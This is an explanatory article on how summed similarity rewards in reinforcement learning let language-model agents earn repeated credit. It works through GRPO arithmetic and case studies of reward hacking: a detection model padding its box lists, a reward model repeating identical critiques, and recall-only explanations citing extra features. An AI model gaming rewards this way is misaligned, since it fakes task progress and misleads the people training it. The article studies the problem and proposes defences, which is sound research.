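# One-to-many credit assignment and reward hacking in reinforcement learning

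## What does it mean to credit many actions against one target?

In reinforcement learning, one-to-many credit assignment lets several actions earn reward from the same item in a reference answer. It matters most in training language-model agents, which are programs that work through a task by calling tools such as a flight search or a web browser. A designer who has a reference answer can reward each of the agent's tool calls according to how closely it resembles a call in that answer. Some reward designs, by default, also reward second and third calls that resemble the same reference call. An agent can then earn more by repeating one passable call than by finishing the task.

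### Policies, returns and advantages

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning as learning by interaction. A program called the agent takes actions in an environment. Each action changes the state of the environment, and the agent may then receive a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) or, at a coarser grain, whole tool calls. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

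A high return is weak evidence that an action was good, because almost any behaviour does well on an easy task. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than a baseline. It is usually written Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from that state under the agent's usual behaviour. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

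Estimating V usually takes a second neural network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without one. The algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same prompt, scores each attempt, and compares each score with those of the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the basic version, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the other three earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The other common convention for the standard deviation divides by three instead of four, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else*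 (2026) lists the standard-deviation convention among the things the estimate depends on, and adds a small constant to the denominator in case the rewards are all equal or nearly so.

GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so one attempt's reward affects the training signal for all the others. *EviRover* (2026), which trains a model to mark visual differences with boxes, treats zero rewards carefully because a zero caused by a broken tool lowers the group mean and changes every other attempt's advantage. An inflated reward raises the mean, which can leave honest attempts below it.

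### Credit assignment and dense rewards

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused an outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 about distributing the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. They describe it as learning how an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience.

The problem grows with the length of the trajectory. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that a single response to a mathematics problem can run from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. An agent with tools works over 10 to more than 100 turns, and in each turn it reasons, makes one or more tool calls and reads the results. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, trajectories averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the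 only reward comes at the end and every token shares one advantage, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct calls after it. Zhang regards this uniform treatment as crude but workable for short trajectories.

Sparse rewards cause a second problem for GRPO. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward and every advantage is 0, and the group contributes nothing to training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes this problem in small models that answer questions by searching, where exactly correct answers are rare. Rewarding partial overlap with the words of the reference answer distinguishes between failed attempts, so training can favor the better ones. This explanation is sensible, but the experimenters did not log the spread of rewards within groups, which a direct test would need. Even if the denser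 reward kept groups informative, it did not produce the best answers. All three reward designs did best on attempts with two searches, where the model trained on exact matches alone scored 0.386, against 0.378 for overlap alone and 0.341 for overlap plus a reward for correct formatting.

Dense rewards for single turns can come from a second model that judges each step, or from restarting the attempt many times from each step and measuring how often it succeeds. *MatchTIR* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging models are prone to bias and hallucination, and that repeated restarts take a great deal of computation and give noisy estimates over long tasks. It instead compares the agent's tool calls with those of a reference solution. A short program can make this comparison because tool calls have a fixed structure (the name of the tool, the names of its parameters and the values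 filled in). Search queries are less suited to it because many different queries may be equally good.

### Scoring a tool call against a reference

A target is an item in the reference that an action can earn credit for. In *MatchTIR* (Proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026), the targets are the tool calls in the reference solution. The method scores the similarity of every call the agent made during a trajectory to every target. With m calls and n targets, the scores form a matrix with m rows and n columns.

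Each score combines three checks. The first gives 1 if the agent called the same tool as the target and 0 otherwise. The second is the Jaccard overlap of the parameter names: the number of names that the two calls share, divided by the number of distinct names that occur in either. The third counts the target's parameters for which the agent supplied the correct value. With k for the number of parameters in the target, the score is

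S = tool match × (tool match + name overlap + correct values) / (2 + k)

The denominator is the highest total that the three checks can reach, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The tool match in front of the fraction sets the score to 0 when the tools differ, even if the parameters agree. Qu and colleagues took the three components from an earlier system, *ToolRL* (2025), which combined similar checks into one correctness reward for the model's output as a whole.

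For example, a user asks an agent to arrange a trip, and the reference solution has two targets. Target g1 is a flight search with three parameters: origin, destination and date. Target g2 is a hotel booking with two parameters: city and arrival date. The agent makes one call for each. Call A searches for flights with the right parameter names but the wrong date, so it scores (1 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 0.8 against g1. Call B books a hotel in the right city but for the wrong date, so it scores (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 against g2. A call scores 0 against any target that uses a different tool.

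| | g1: flight search | g2: hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Call A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Call B | 0 | 0.75 |

The formula gives partial credit to calls that have the right form. A flight search with the right parameter names and three wrong values would still score (1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.4, although its results would be useless to the traveller. This partial credit is useful during training because it separates a bad flight search from no flight search. It also means that the score measures a call's resemblance to a target rather than its contribution to the task.

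Designers build similar tables for other tasks. In object detection, the actions are boxes a model draws on an image and the targets are the reference boxes. *VLM-R1* (2025) trains a vision-language model on such a task. *EviRover* scores a box by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and gives partial credit from an overlap of 0.1 upwards, again to obtain a denser signal. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the actions are critiques a model writes and the targets are critiques by human reviewers. For search agents, the targets can be facts. *EG-GRPO* (2026) splits the evidence for a question into K claims, each worth 1/K, and uses a language model to find the retrieved passages that support each claim. An agent may fetch the same fact at turn 2 and again at turn 9, so *EG-GRPO* credits only its first appearance.

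The reference can be a successful attempt at the task instead of something a human provides. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) scores the steps of failed attempts by their similarity to a successful one, and matching a given position in the successful attempt earns credit only once.

*SHUSH* (2026) concerns assistants that watch a video and speak unprompted, and its targets are stretches of time in which a remark is due. A remark inside the stretch earns the full score, and a remark slightly early or late earns less. If the score falls to zero over four seconds, a remark two seconds early earns 0.5. Several remarks can fall within one stretch, and one remark can fit several stretches if they overlap. A row of the matrix can then hold more than one positive score. This does not happen in the trip example, but it would if the reference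 contained both an outbound and a return flight.

Other video systems reward retrieving frames. *Video-MTR* (2025) does so at each turn, and the model can retrieve frames many times within one attempt. An early design in *FrameThinker* (2025) is a limiting case, since it rewarded the model for looking up a frame number without comparing anything with a reference.

### From scores to rewards

A similarity matrix only records comparisons, so the designer still has to turn it into rewards. The danger at this step is reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes this as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. A pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′),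 where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. In the paper's example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning those two rooms earns more of the true reward.

This standard is hard to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Practically every reward built from similarity scores is therefore hackable by their definition. The definition also requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would ever move from the better policy to the worse. It is more useful for a designer to know how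 easy the bad policy is to find. An exploit is more worrying if the agent only has to repeat what it has just done than if it has to discover an obscure flaw in the scoring program.

Repetition is an easy way to exploit a summed similarity reward, which adds up the scores of all the actions without checking whether an earlier action has already earned credit for the same target. Qu and colleagues warn of this right after defining their matrix. If the raw scores are used as rewards, an agent can hack the reward by repeatedly calling similar tools and collecting a high score each time. They give this as a reason for their design, but do not at that point report a training run in which it happened.

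Their own method has two versions. The first uses one-to-one matching, which pairs each call with at most one target and each target with at most one call, so a target gives reward only once. The second, which Qu and colleagues call "one-to-many" alignment, lets several calls draw on the same target. Both this version and the summed similarity reward give one-to-many credit, in the sense that several actions can earn reward from one target, but they reward those actions very differently. The summed reward gives the full score every time, whereas the second version of *MatchTIR* makes calls that resemble the same target share it. It does this with optimal transport, a method that spreads fixed amounts of weight from calls to targets with the smallest total mismatch.

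If the flight search times out, a competent assistant would try again. That retry is useful, unlike a duplicate, which is an action identical or nearly identical to an earlier one that adds nothing to the task. Suppose call A succeeds and the agent repeats it word for word. The traveller still has no hotel, but the matrix gains another row with the same scores as the first call, 0.8 under g1 and 0 under g2, and a reward that sums the scores counts both.

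## Why does adding up similarity scores reward repetition?

### Every copy earns the full score

Under a summed similarity reward, a call that scores s earns s every time the agent makes it, so k copies earn k × s. The ninth copy is worth exactly as much as the first. Skalse and colleagues write the general relationship as a formula. A policy's expected return is the reward for each pair of state and action, multiplied by the average (discounted) number of times the policy visits that pair, and added up over all pairs:

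J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The return is linear in the visit counts F, so every visit to a pair with a positive reward adds that reward to the return, and only discounting makes later visits add less.

In the trip example, the agent earns 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55 by making the flight search (call A) and the hotel booking (call B). It earns more, 1.6, by making call A twice and skipping the hotel. Five copies of call A earn 4.0. Qu and colleagues limit their agents to 10 turns. An agent that makes one call per turn and keeps the last turn for its answer can make call A nine times, which earns 7.2.

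Designers usually add a reward for the final answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, an honest agent earns at most 2.55. An agent that makes call A four times earns 3.2, even if it gets nothing for its answer. Repeating a call that scores s earns more than honest work once the number of copies, k, exceeds (H + R) / s, where H is the honest total before the final-answer reward and R is that reward. Even a poor call can be repeated this way, since a flight search with three wrong values scores only 0.4, but nine copies earn 3.6.

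If a designer raised R above 5.65, an honest attempt with a correct answer would earn more than nine copies of call A without one. But the agent could earn even more by making both calls, repeating call A in the seven spare turns and then answering correctly. This earns 7.15 + R, against 1.55 + R for the honest attempt. A large final-answer reward therefore gives the agent a reason to finish the task but doesn't stop it from padding. Repeating a flight search wastes time and computation, while repeating call B would leave the traveller with several hotel bookings.

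Repetition still scores higher with discounting. With γ = 0.9, nine copies have a discounted return of 0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁹) / (1 − 0.9) = 4.90, compared with 2.29 for the honest attempt with its correct answer.

### What GRPO does with the raw totals

Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at the trip task and, for simplicity, none receives a final-answer reward. Two attempts make both calls, one stops after the flight search, and one repeats the flight search five times. The mean total is 1.975 and the population standard deviation is 1.21.

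| Attempt | Raw total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.55 | −0.35 |
| A and B | 1.55 | −0.35 |
| A only | 0.8 | −0.97 |
| A five times | 4.0 | +1.68 |

Training makes both complete attempts less likely, although no other attempt did more of the task. If the fourth attempt had also been complete, the three complete attempts would each have had an advantage of +0.58, so one copying attempt is enough to make the advantage of a complete attempt negative. Using the sample standard deviation gives advantages slightly closer to zero (−0.30, −0.84 and +1.45) with the same signs.

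Further copies add little to the copier's advantage because it has an upper limit. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that when one reward in a group of G attempts grows without limit, its advantage approaches √(G − 1) and all the others approach −1/√(G − 1). For four attempts, the limits are +1.73 and −0.58. With nine copies instead of five, the copier's advantage is already +1.72. But the advantage gap between a complete attempt and one that omits the hotel shrinks from 0.62 to 0.29, so the model learns less from the group about finishing the task.

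At the other extreme, a tiny lead in reward can produce a large advantage. If three attempts earn 1.55 and the fourth earns 1.6 by making call A twice, its lead of 0.05 gives it an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone success among three failures. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives this for groups of any size. When one reward is slightly higher and the rest are equal, the size of the difference cancels out. With two attempts per group, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

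Some designers therefore subtract the mean but skip the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that the division gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 much the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Rewards in that work rose faster and peaked higher without the division, though a higher reward is not evidence against reward hacking. Skipping the division would reduce the advantage from the 0.05 lead to about 0.04, but nine copies would give an advantage of 4.43, and more copies would raise it without limit.

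Another option is to give the similarity scores a small weight relative to the final answer. If the weight is 0.1 and the two complete attempts each earn a reward of 1 for a correct answer, their advantages are +0.97 each, and the attempt with five copies gets −0.63. This works as long as some attempts answer correctly. When all four fail, only the similarity scores differ, so the division cancels the weight and the advantages return to those in the table. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves this cancellation for groups in which the dense reward accounts for most of the spread.

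Wang also tested it with a dense reward for predicting the next observation in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Runs with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all ended with success rates of 1% or less, and removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the baseline. That reward did not encourage repeated actions, so the experiment is evidence for the arithmetic of the weight but not for the incentive to copy. The result is still a warning, because designers add dense rewards specifically for groups in which every attempt fails.

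Assigning credit turn by turn does not help if the rewards are wrong. Qu and colleagues add a second advantage that, at each turn, compares attempts by their discounted rewards from that turn onwards. If they used raw scores instead of matched ones, these rewards would total 2.75 for the copier from turn 2 onwards and 0.75 for a complete attempt. Counting the attempt that stopped as 0, the second copy of the flight search would get an advantage of +1.65, and the hotel booking would get −0.31.

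### The first repetition comes by chance

GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that it samples. If every attempt makes the same two calls and earns 1.55, all the advantages are zero, and GRPO can't reinforce copying until an attempt happens to repeat a call.

If an attempt contains a profitable repetition with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. Qu and colleagues sample 16 attempts per prompt. At p = 1%, about 15% of groups would contain a profitable repetition, or about 38 groups in a batch of 256 prompts. At p = 0.01%, there would be only one such group in every two or three batches, but training runs over many batches, so some would still appear.

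After the first repetition, the model can keep raising its reward through small changes in behaviour. Two copies score 1.6, three score 2.4 and four score 3.2, so it never has to pass through a lower-scoring policy to reach a higher-scoring one. Good early results are little reassurance, because Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

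Failed calls probably make the first repetition more likely. Qu and colleagues tested two models. Before training, 85% of the smaller model's calls failed, as did 81% of the larger model's. Qu and colleagues did not count retries, but retrying is an obvious response to a failed call. The similarity formula compares the text of a call with the reference and ignores what the tool returned, so a search scores the same whether it times out or finds a flight.

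The training settings also affect how easily a model learns to copy. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, describes how GRPO normally adds a penalty to its loss for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty holds back copying only if the reference policy rarely copies. GRPO also clips its updates. With a limit of 20%, it stops pushing up the probability of a token that started at 0.01 once that probability passes 0.012 in one update. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, drops the penalty to encourage exploration and raises the upper clipping limit so that the model learns more from unlikely tokens. Both changes help a model pick up rare good moves, but they would also help it pick up rare repetitions.

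### Why filtering out copies is not enough

Ignoring any call whose text matches an earlier one does little to fix this in the trip example, because call A has the wrong date and the formula treats all wrong dates alike. An agent that searches for flights on 3, 4 and 5 May, when the traveller wants to leave on 6 May, makes three different calls that each score 0.8. With image boxes, changing one coordinate is enough. If an agent shifts a 100-by-100-pixel box sideways by one pixel, the new box has an intersection over union of 0.98 with the old one, so its score against a target hardly changes. When exact copies earn nothing and altered copies earn the full score, training favours altered copies.

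A looser filter removes actions that are merely similar. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses one for a different purpose, splitting compound sentences into separate claims for fact-checking. It turns each claim into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and flags two claims as repetitions if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is 0.92 or more. This can catch paraphrases that a comparison of words would underrate, such as "X is large" and "X is big", which mean the same but share only two of their four distinct words. In the paper's worked example, a claim about Einstein's theory of relativity and one about his Nobel Prize have a similarity of 0.41, so both stay.

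Actions are harder to separate in this way. Changing the search date from 4 May to 5 May is useless and changing it from 5 May to 6 May fixes the search, but both edits alter a single digit. A threshold loose enough to catch the useless change is likely to remove the correction as well. It may also remove the search for a return flight, which uses the same tool with the two cities swapped. A retry after a time-out is identical to the first call, so even the strict filter discards it. Comparing actions with each other doesn't show whether an earlier action has already met the target, which is the most important fact.

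### A reward with diminishing returns

A reward rule can use that fact by counting, for each target, only the best score that any action has reached:

F(X) = Σⱼ maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ

X is the set of calls in the attempt, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of call i to target j. After call A, another search with a wrong date adds nothing, booking the hotel adds 0.75, and a corrected flight search that scores 1.0 adds 0.2.

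| Calls | Summed reward | Best score per target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| A five times | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| A with five different wrong dates | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| A, corrected A, B | 2.55 | 1.75 |

The total cannot exceed the number of targets, however many calls the agent makes. But the rule still lets one call count towards several targets if it resembles them all.

The difference between the two columns is an instance of a general property called submodularity. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward F as submodular if, for any set A contained in a larger set B and any new item v outside B,

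F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B)

A reward is submodular if adding an item to a collection never gains more than adding it to a smaller part of that collection. If the gain is the same whatever the collection already contains, the reward is also modular, as a plain sum is. The best-score rule is submodular because the best score for a target can only rise as the agent makes more calls, which leaves less room for improvement. Prajapat and colleagues study a task with a similar rule, in which an agent collects fruit on a grid and earns a reward for each kind only up to a fixed quota.

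The experiments compared agents rewarded only for what each step added to the earlier ones with agents rewarded for the plain sum of every step's full value, even when steps repeated each other. In a simulated survey of gorilla nests, a drone trained on the plain sum stayed over one area with many nests. In a car-racing simulation, the plain-sum agent explored a little and then stood still at the start of the track, while the agent trained on added gains learned to drive round it. The plain-sum agents were maximising the reward they had been given, but they did badly on the coverage the designers wanted.

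Diminishing returns make the optimisation problem harder in theory. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best policy on every problem with a submodular reward. Their own algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least a share 1 − c of the best possible return in small, fully tabulated problems, where the curvature c measures how far an item's gain can fall. For duplicates, the case that matters here, the gain falls to zero, so c is 1 and the guaranteed share is zero. The experiments are more encouraging, but the subject has had little follow-up. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) identifies only one earlier study, the one by Prajapat and colleagues.

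### Paying once makes the reward depend on history

Under a rule that rewards each target only once, call A earns 0.8 the first time and 0 the second, so the reward for an action depends on what the agent did before. A reward is Markovian if the current state and action are enough to determine it. The summed reward is Markovian because a call's score depends only on the call and the reference. The once-per-target reward is Markovian only if the state records which targets the agent has already been rewarded for. Hyde and Santos (2024) point out in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* that the optimality guarantees of many reinforcement learning algorithms require a Markovian reward.

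A reward machine can supply the missing record. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small finite-state machine that changes state when certain events occur and sets the reward according to its current state. In one example, an agent must bring both coffee and mail to an office. The machine has separate states for having neither, only the coffee, only the mail, or both. The trip example needs the same four states, with the flight search and the hotel booking in place of the coffee and the mail. The reward is non-Markovian if the state describes only the environment, but becomes Markovian if the state also includes the machine's state.

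The record needs one yes or no per target, so a reward machine needs up to 2ⁿ states for n targets, or 2,048 for 11. Under the best-score rule, the record must instead hold the best score so far for each target, so that a corrected call earns only the improvement. Recording every state the agent has visited would also work, but Prajapat and colleagues warn that the number of possible states then grows exponentially. Reward machines can express "already claimed" and a fixed quota, but not a penalty that depends on an unlimited count of repetitions. The original version also outputs fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends it to noisy rewards, which would suit a similarity score from an inconsistent judge.

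A language-model agent usually has its earlier calls in its context, so it can often work without a separate record. The context doesn't include the reference, so the agent can't tell that call A claimed a target, but it does show that call A was already made. Prajapat and colleagues note that transformer policies can capture such history. Their policy-update formula also holds for any reward defined on the set of visited states, so training does not strictly require a Markovian reward.

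But the agent needs access to its history. The agents in Wang's experiments see the current observation and a summary of limited length. If the summary drops a flight search from turn 2, the agent at turn 9 cannot tell whether searching again will earn 0.8 or nothing. How much this matters depends on the task. In the experiments by Prajapat and colleagues, agents without memory collected fruit almost as well as agents with memory. In a building with two rooms, though, agents without memory explored mainly one side, while agents that tracked their history learned to visit the other room as well.

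## Have trained models collected the same credit repeatedly?

The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them each time they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

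Rewards add up here as they do with a summed similarity reward, since a reappearing target is worth the same on every visit. The case otherwise differs greatly from tool calls, because the game treats a returning target as new, there is no reference answer, and the agent was not a language model. It does show that training can lead an agent to find a high-reward loop and keep repeating it.

Most reports of this kind of behaviour are anecdotes. To document more such behaviour, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems behaving in surprising ways, 16 of them new. Three papers on language and vision-language models describe the rewards and training in enough detail to show what the models gained by padding their answers.

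### Boxes that cost nothing

*VLM-R1* reported in April 2025 that a vision-language model had learned to pad its lists of detected objects. The model, a 3.75-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, receives an image and a list of things to find, and answers with labelled boxes. The researchers trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts per prompt and two passes through a dataset of images with detailed descriptions. They added one to three descriptions from other images to the prompts so the model also had to recognise when something was absent.

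The reward was average precision, a standard measure in object detection. A program goes down the list of the model's boxes for one category and checks whether each overlaps a reference box that no earlier box has matched. After each box, it updates the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that matched a new reference box, and the recall, which is the share of reference boxes matched so far. Average precision is the mean, over recall levels from 0 to 1, of the best precision reached at that recall or higher. Averaging this over categories gives the mean average precision, or mAP.

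Each reference box earns credit only once under this measure, as in one-to-one matching, so a duplicate box earns nothing. Models could still pad their answers with categories that weren't in the image. *VLM-R1* traces these surplus categories to the official evaluation program of COCO, a widely used detection benchmark, which skips any category that has no reference box in the image. If a prompt asks for a dog and an umbrella and the image contains no umbrella, a box labelled "umbrella" doesn't change the reward. A model that leaves out a category that is present loses its whole score for that category, so listing every category in the prompt is the safe choice.

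The definition of average precision also explains why duplicates lowered the reward so little. Suppose an image contains two dogs and the model puts a correct box around one of them, which gives an average precision of about 0.5. Suppose also that all boxes have the same confidence, so their order in the list decides the result. Adding nine exact copies of the correct box doesn't change the score, because precision counts only where recall rises, and the copies don't raise recall. If the model instead adds nine wrong boxes and then a correct box around the second dog, the score rises to about 0.6, although only two of the eleven boxes are right.

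Copies lower the score when a correct box comes after them. With one copy between two correct boxes, the average precision is about 0.83 instead of 1. Copies at the end of the list don't lower the score, and extra guesses there can raise it. The scoring therefore encouraged the model to write long lists and did little to discourage copies.

The model's outputs became much longer during training, especially in runs without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In one example from the paper, the model listed many boxes with identical coordinates, some on the right objects and some on the wrong ones, and still received a fairly high reward.

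The researchers then multiplied the mAP by a factor that falls as the list grows too long, and called the result the odLength reward:

reward = min(1, number of reference boxes / number of predicted boxes) × mAP

In the example with two dogs, one correct box still earns about 0.5. Adding nine copies of that box makes the factor 2/10, so the reward falls to 0.1. Adding nine wrong guesses and a box on the second dog instead makes the factor 2/11, and the reward is about 0.11. Outputs stayed short and stable under this reward, and accuracy improved on both benchmarks. In the table, mAP, precision and recall are for a filtered part of COCO, and the last column is the overall score on OVDEval, a harder detection benchmark.

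| Reward used in training | mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.2 | 56.06 | 33.79 | 25.46 |
| Average precision at one overlap threshold | 11.4 | 45.33 | 31.85 | 21.46 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.02 | 33.34 | 21.68 |
| odLength | 21.1 | 67.34 | 43.84 | 31.01 |

Training on plain mAP left the model worse than the original, even on mAP. The reward was computed one image at a time and skipped absent categories, whereas the COCO test prompts the model for all 80 categories and scores every one, so surplus boxes count as errors. Recall was also slightly below the original model's, so the padded lists did not find more objects. *VLM-R1* is inconsistent about two of these figures, since its text gives the odLength model a precision of 57.57 and a recall of 43.73. The difference in recall is trivial, but a precision of 57.57 would be only slightly better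 than the original model's.

The factor penalises both duplicates and surplus categories, so the comparison can't show how much harm each does. *VLM-R1* gives an example of the duplicates but doesn't count them, and it reports one score per reward with no spread between repeated runs. The factor also doesn't penalise some duplicates. If an image contains four dogs and the model finds two, it can list each of them twice without penalty, because the number of boxes it lists still equals the number of reference boxes.

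### Critiques that repeat themselves

Copies seem to have earned reward directly in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026). The models are generative reward models, which read two answers to a prompt, write a critique and name the better answer. Rewarding only the verdict gives a noisy signal, because a model that guesses is right half the time. Even strong models often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique, and the researchers put the share at 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

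They therefore added a reward for critiques that resemble a human reviewer's. A correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an answer in an invalid format −1. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, measures similarity by extracting the main arguments from the model's critique and the human's and counting the matches. If the similarity is above 0.5, a correct verdict also earns a bonus of up to 1.

The first version measured similarity by recall, the share of the human's arguments that also appear in the model's critique. If the human made three arguments and the model makes one of them, recall is 1/3. If the model lists ten complaints and two of them match, recall doubles to 2/3, and the eight misses don't lower it. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell.

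The researchers replaced recall with F1, which combines it with precision, the share of the model's arguments that match:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ten complaints with two matches now score 0.31, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. But when training ran for longer, the model began to raise its reward another way, by repeating identical critiques. Its answers became far too long, the reward for its critiques rose implausibly, and the reward for correct verdicts fell.

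F1 would not reward repeating an argument if the scoring model counted correctly. In the earlier example, the human critique has three arguments and the model makes one of them. Its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5, which just misses the bonus. If the model repeats the argument and the scorer merges the two copies, F1 stays at 0.5. If the scorer counts the copy as a separate, unmatched argument, F1 drops to 0.4. F1 rises to 0.8 and earns the bonus only if the scorer counts the copy as separate and also matches it to a second human argument.

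The most likely explanation is therefore that the scoring model sometimes credited the same argument more than once. But the longer runs also used a learned model, MetaRM, to predict rewards for prompts that had no human critique, and MetaRM may have overrated long or repetitive text on its own. The paper's account of the exploit does not distinguish between these two explanations.

To fix this, the researchers changed the scoring model's instructions. The scoring model must first check whether a critique makes the same point several times and, if so, give the critique 0 for precision, recall and F1. Otherwise, it counts the distinct human and model-written arguments and looks for a match for each human argument, using each model-written argument at most once. This is close to one-to-one matching, done by a language model.

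The check is strict enough that a critique could lose its whole bonus for naming a decisive error and mentioning it again in the last sentence, just as it could for copying one line twenty times. A correct verdict still earns 1 without the bonus.

The evidence for both exploits is thin. An appendix describes them in a few sentences, without reward curves, counts of repeated critiques or results before and after the new instructions. The main experiments trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 164,000 pairs of answers, of which about 36,000 came with human critiques, for 1,200 steps with eight attempts per prompt. It isn't clear which of the runs produced the exploits. The finished 7-billion-parameter model did benefit from the reward for critiques, with an average score over seven benchmarks of 0.634, against 0.616 for a model trained without it. (The paper prints 0.648 for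 the first average, but the seven scores listed give 0.634.)

An accuracy test before training did not predict the problem. The researchers had labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and compared several automatic measures with their labels. A recall measure with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer did best, agreeing with 46 labels. The cheaper F1 measure that they eventually used agreed with 42. The critiques came from a model that had not yet been trained on recall, so the test could show little about what a model would write after that training.

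### A recall-only reward next to an exact one

Both papers measure quality with benchmarks, so neither can show exactly how far a padded answer falls short of what the designers wanted. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute every answer's true reward. The model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a tool call. The policy is an ordered list of rules over ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the number of earlier violations.

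There are only 124,416 combinations of these features, so a program can check them all. It lists every minimal sufficient reason for a decision, meaning a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if any feature is removed from the set. An explanation has high precision if most of the features it cites belong to such a reason, and high recall if it cites every feature in one reason. The exact reward is the F1 of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. The recall-only reward is recall minus the same penalties.

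Suppose three features determine a decision, and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Recall is 1, so the recall-only reward is at its maximum. Precision is 3/8, and the exact reward is 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on sample explanations. They then trained copies of the fine-tuned model for 150 steps on different rewards, using a simple form of GRPO with eight explanations per prompt. They tested each copy on 96 decisions from four policies not used in training. The table gives the exact reward on this test with its standard error, and the average number of features cited in the first and last 20 steps of training.

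| Reward used in training | Exact reward on test | Features cited |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.731 ± 0.020 | not applicable |
| Exact, seed 11 | 0.838 ± 0.019 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Exact, seed 12 | 0.905 ± 0.016 | 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Recall only, one run | 0.692 ± 0.017 | 6.1 → 7.4 |

The two runs with the exact reward differ by 0.067, so the random choices fixed by a run's seed matter, but the recall-only run is 0.146 below the worse of them, more than five times the combined standard error. It is also 0.039 below the starting model, but that difference is less certain, at about one and a half standard errors if the two errors are independent. The recall-only model did very well on the reward it was trained on, scoring 0.974 on the same test.

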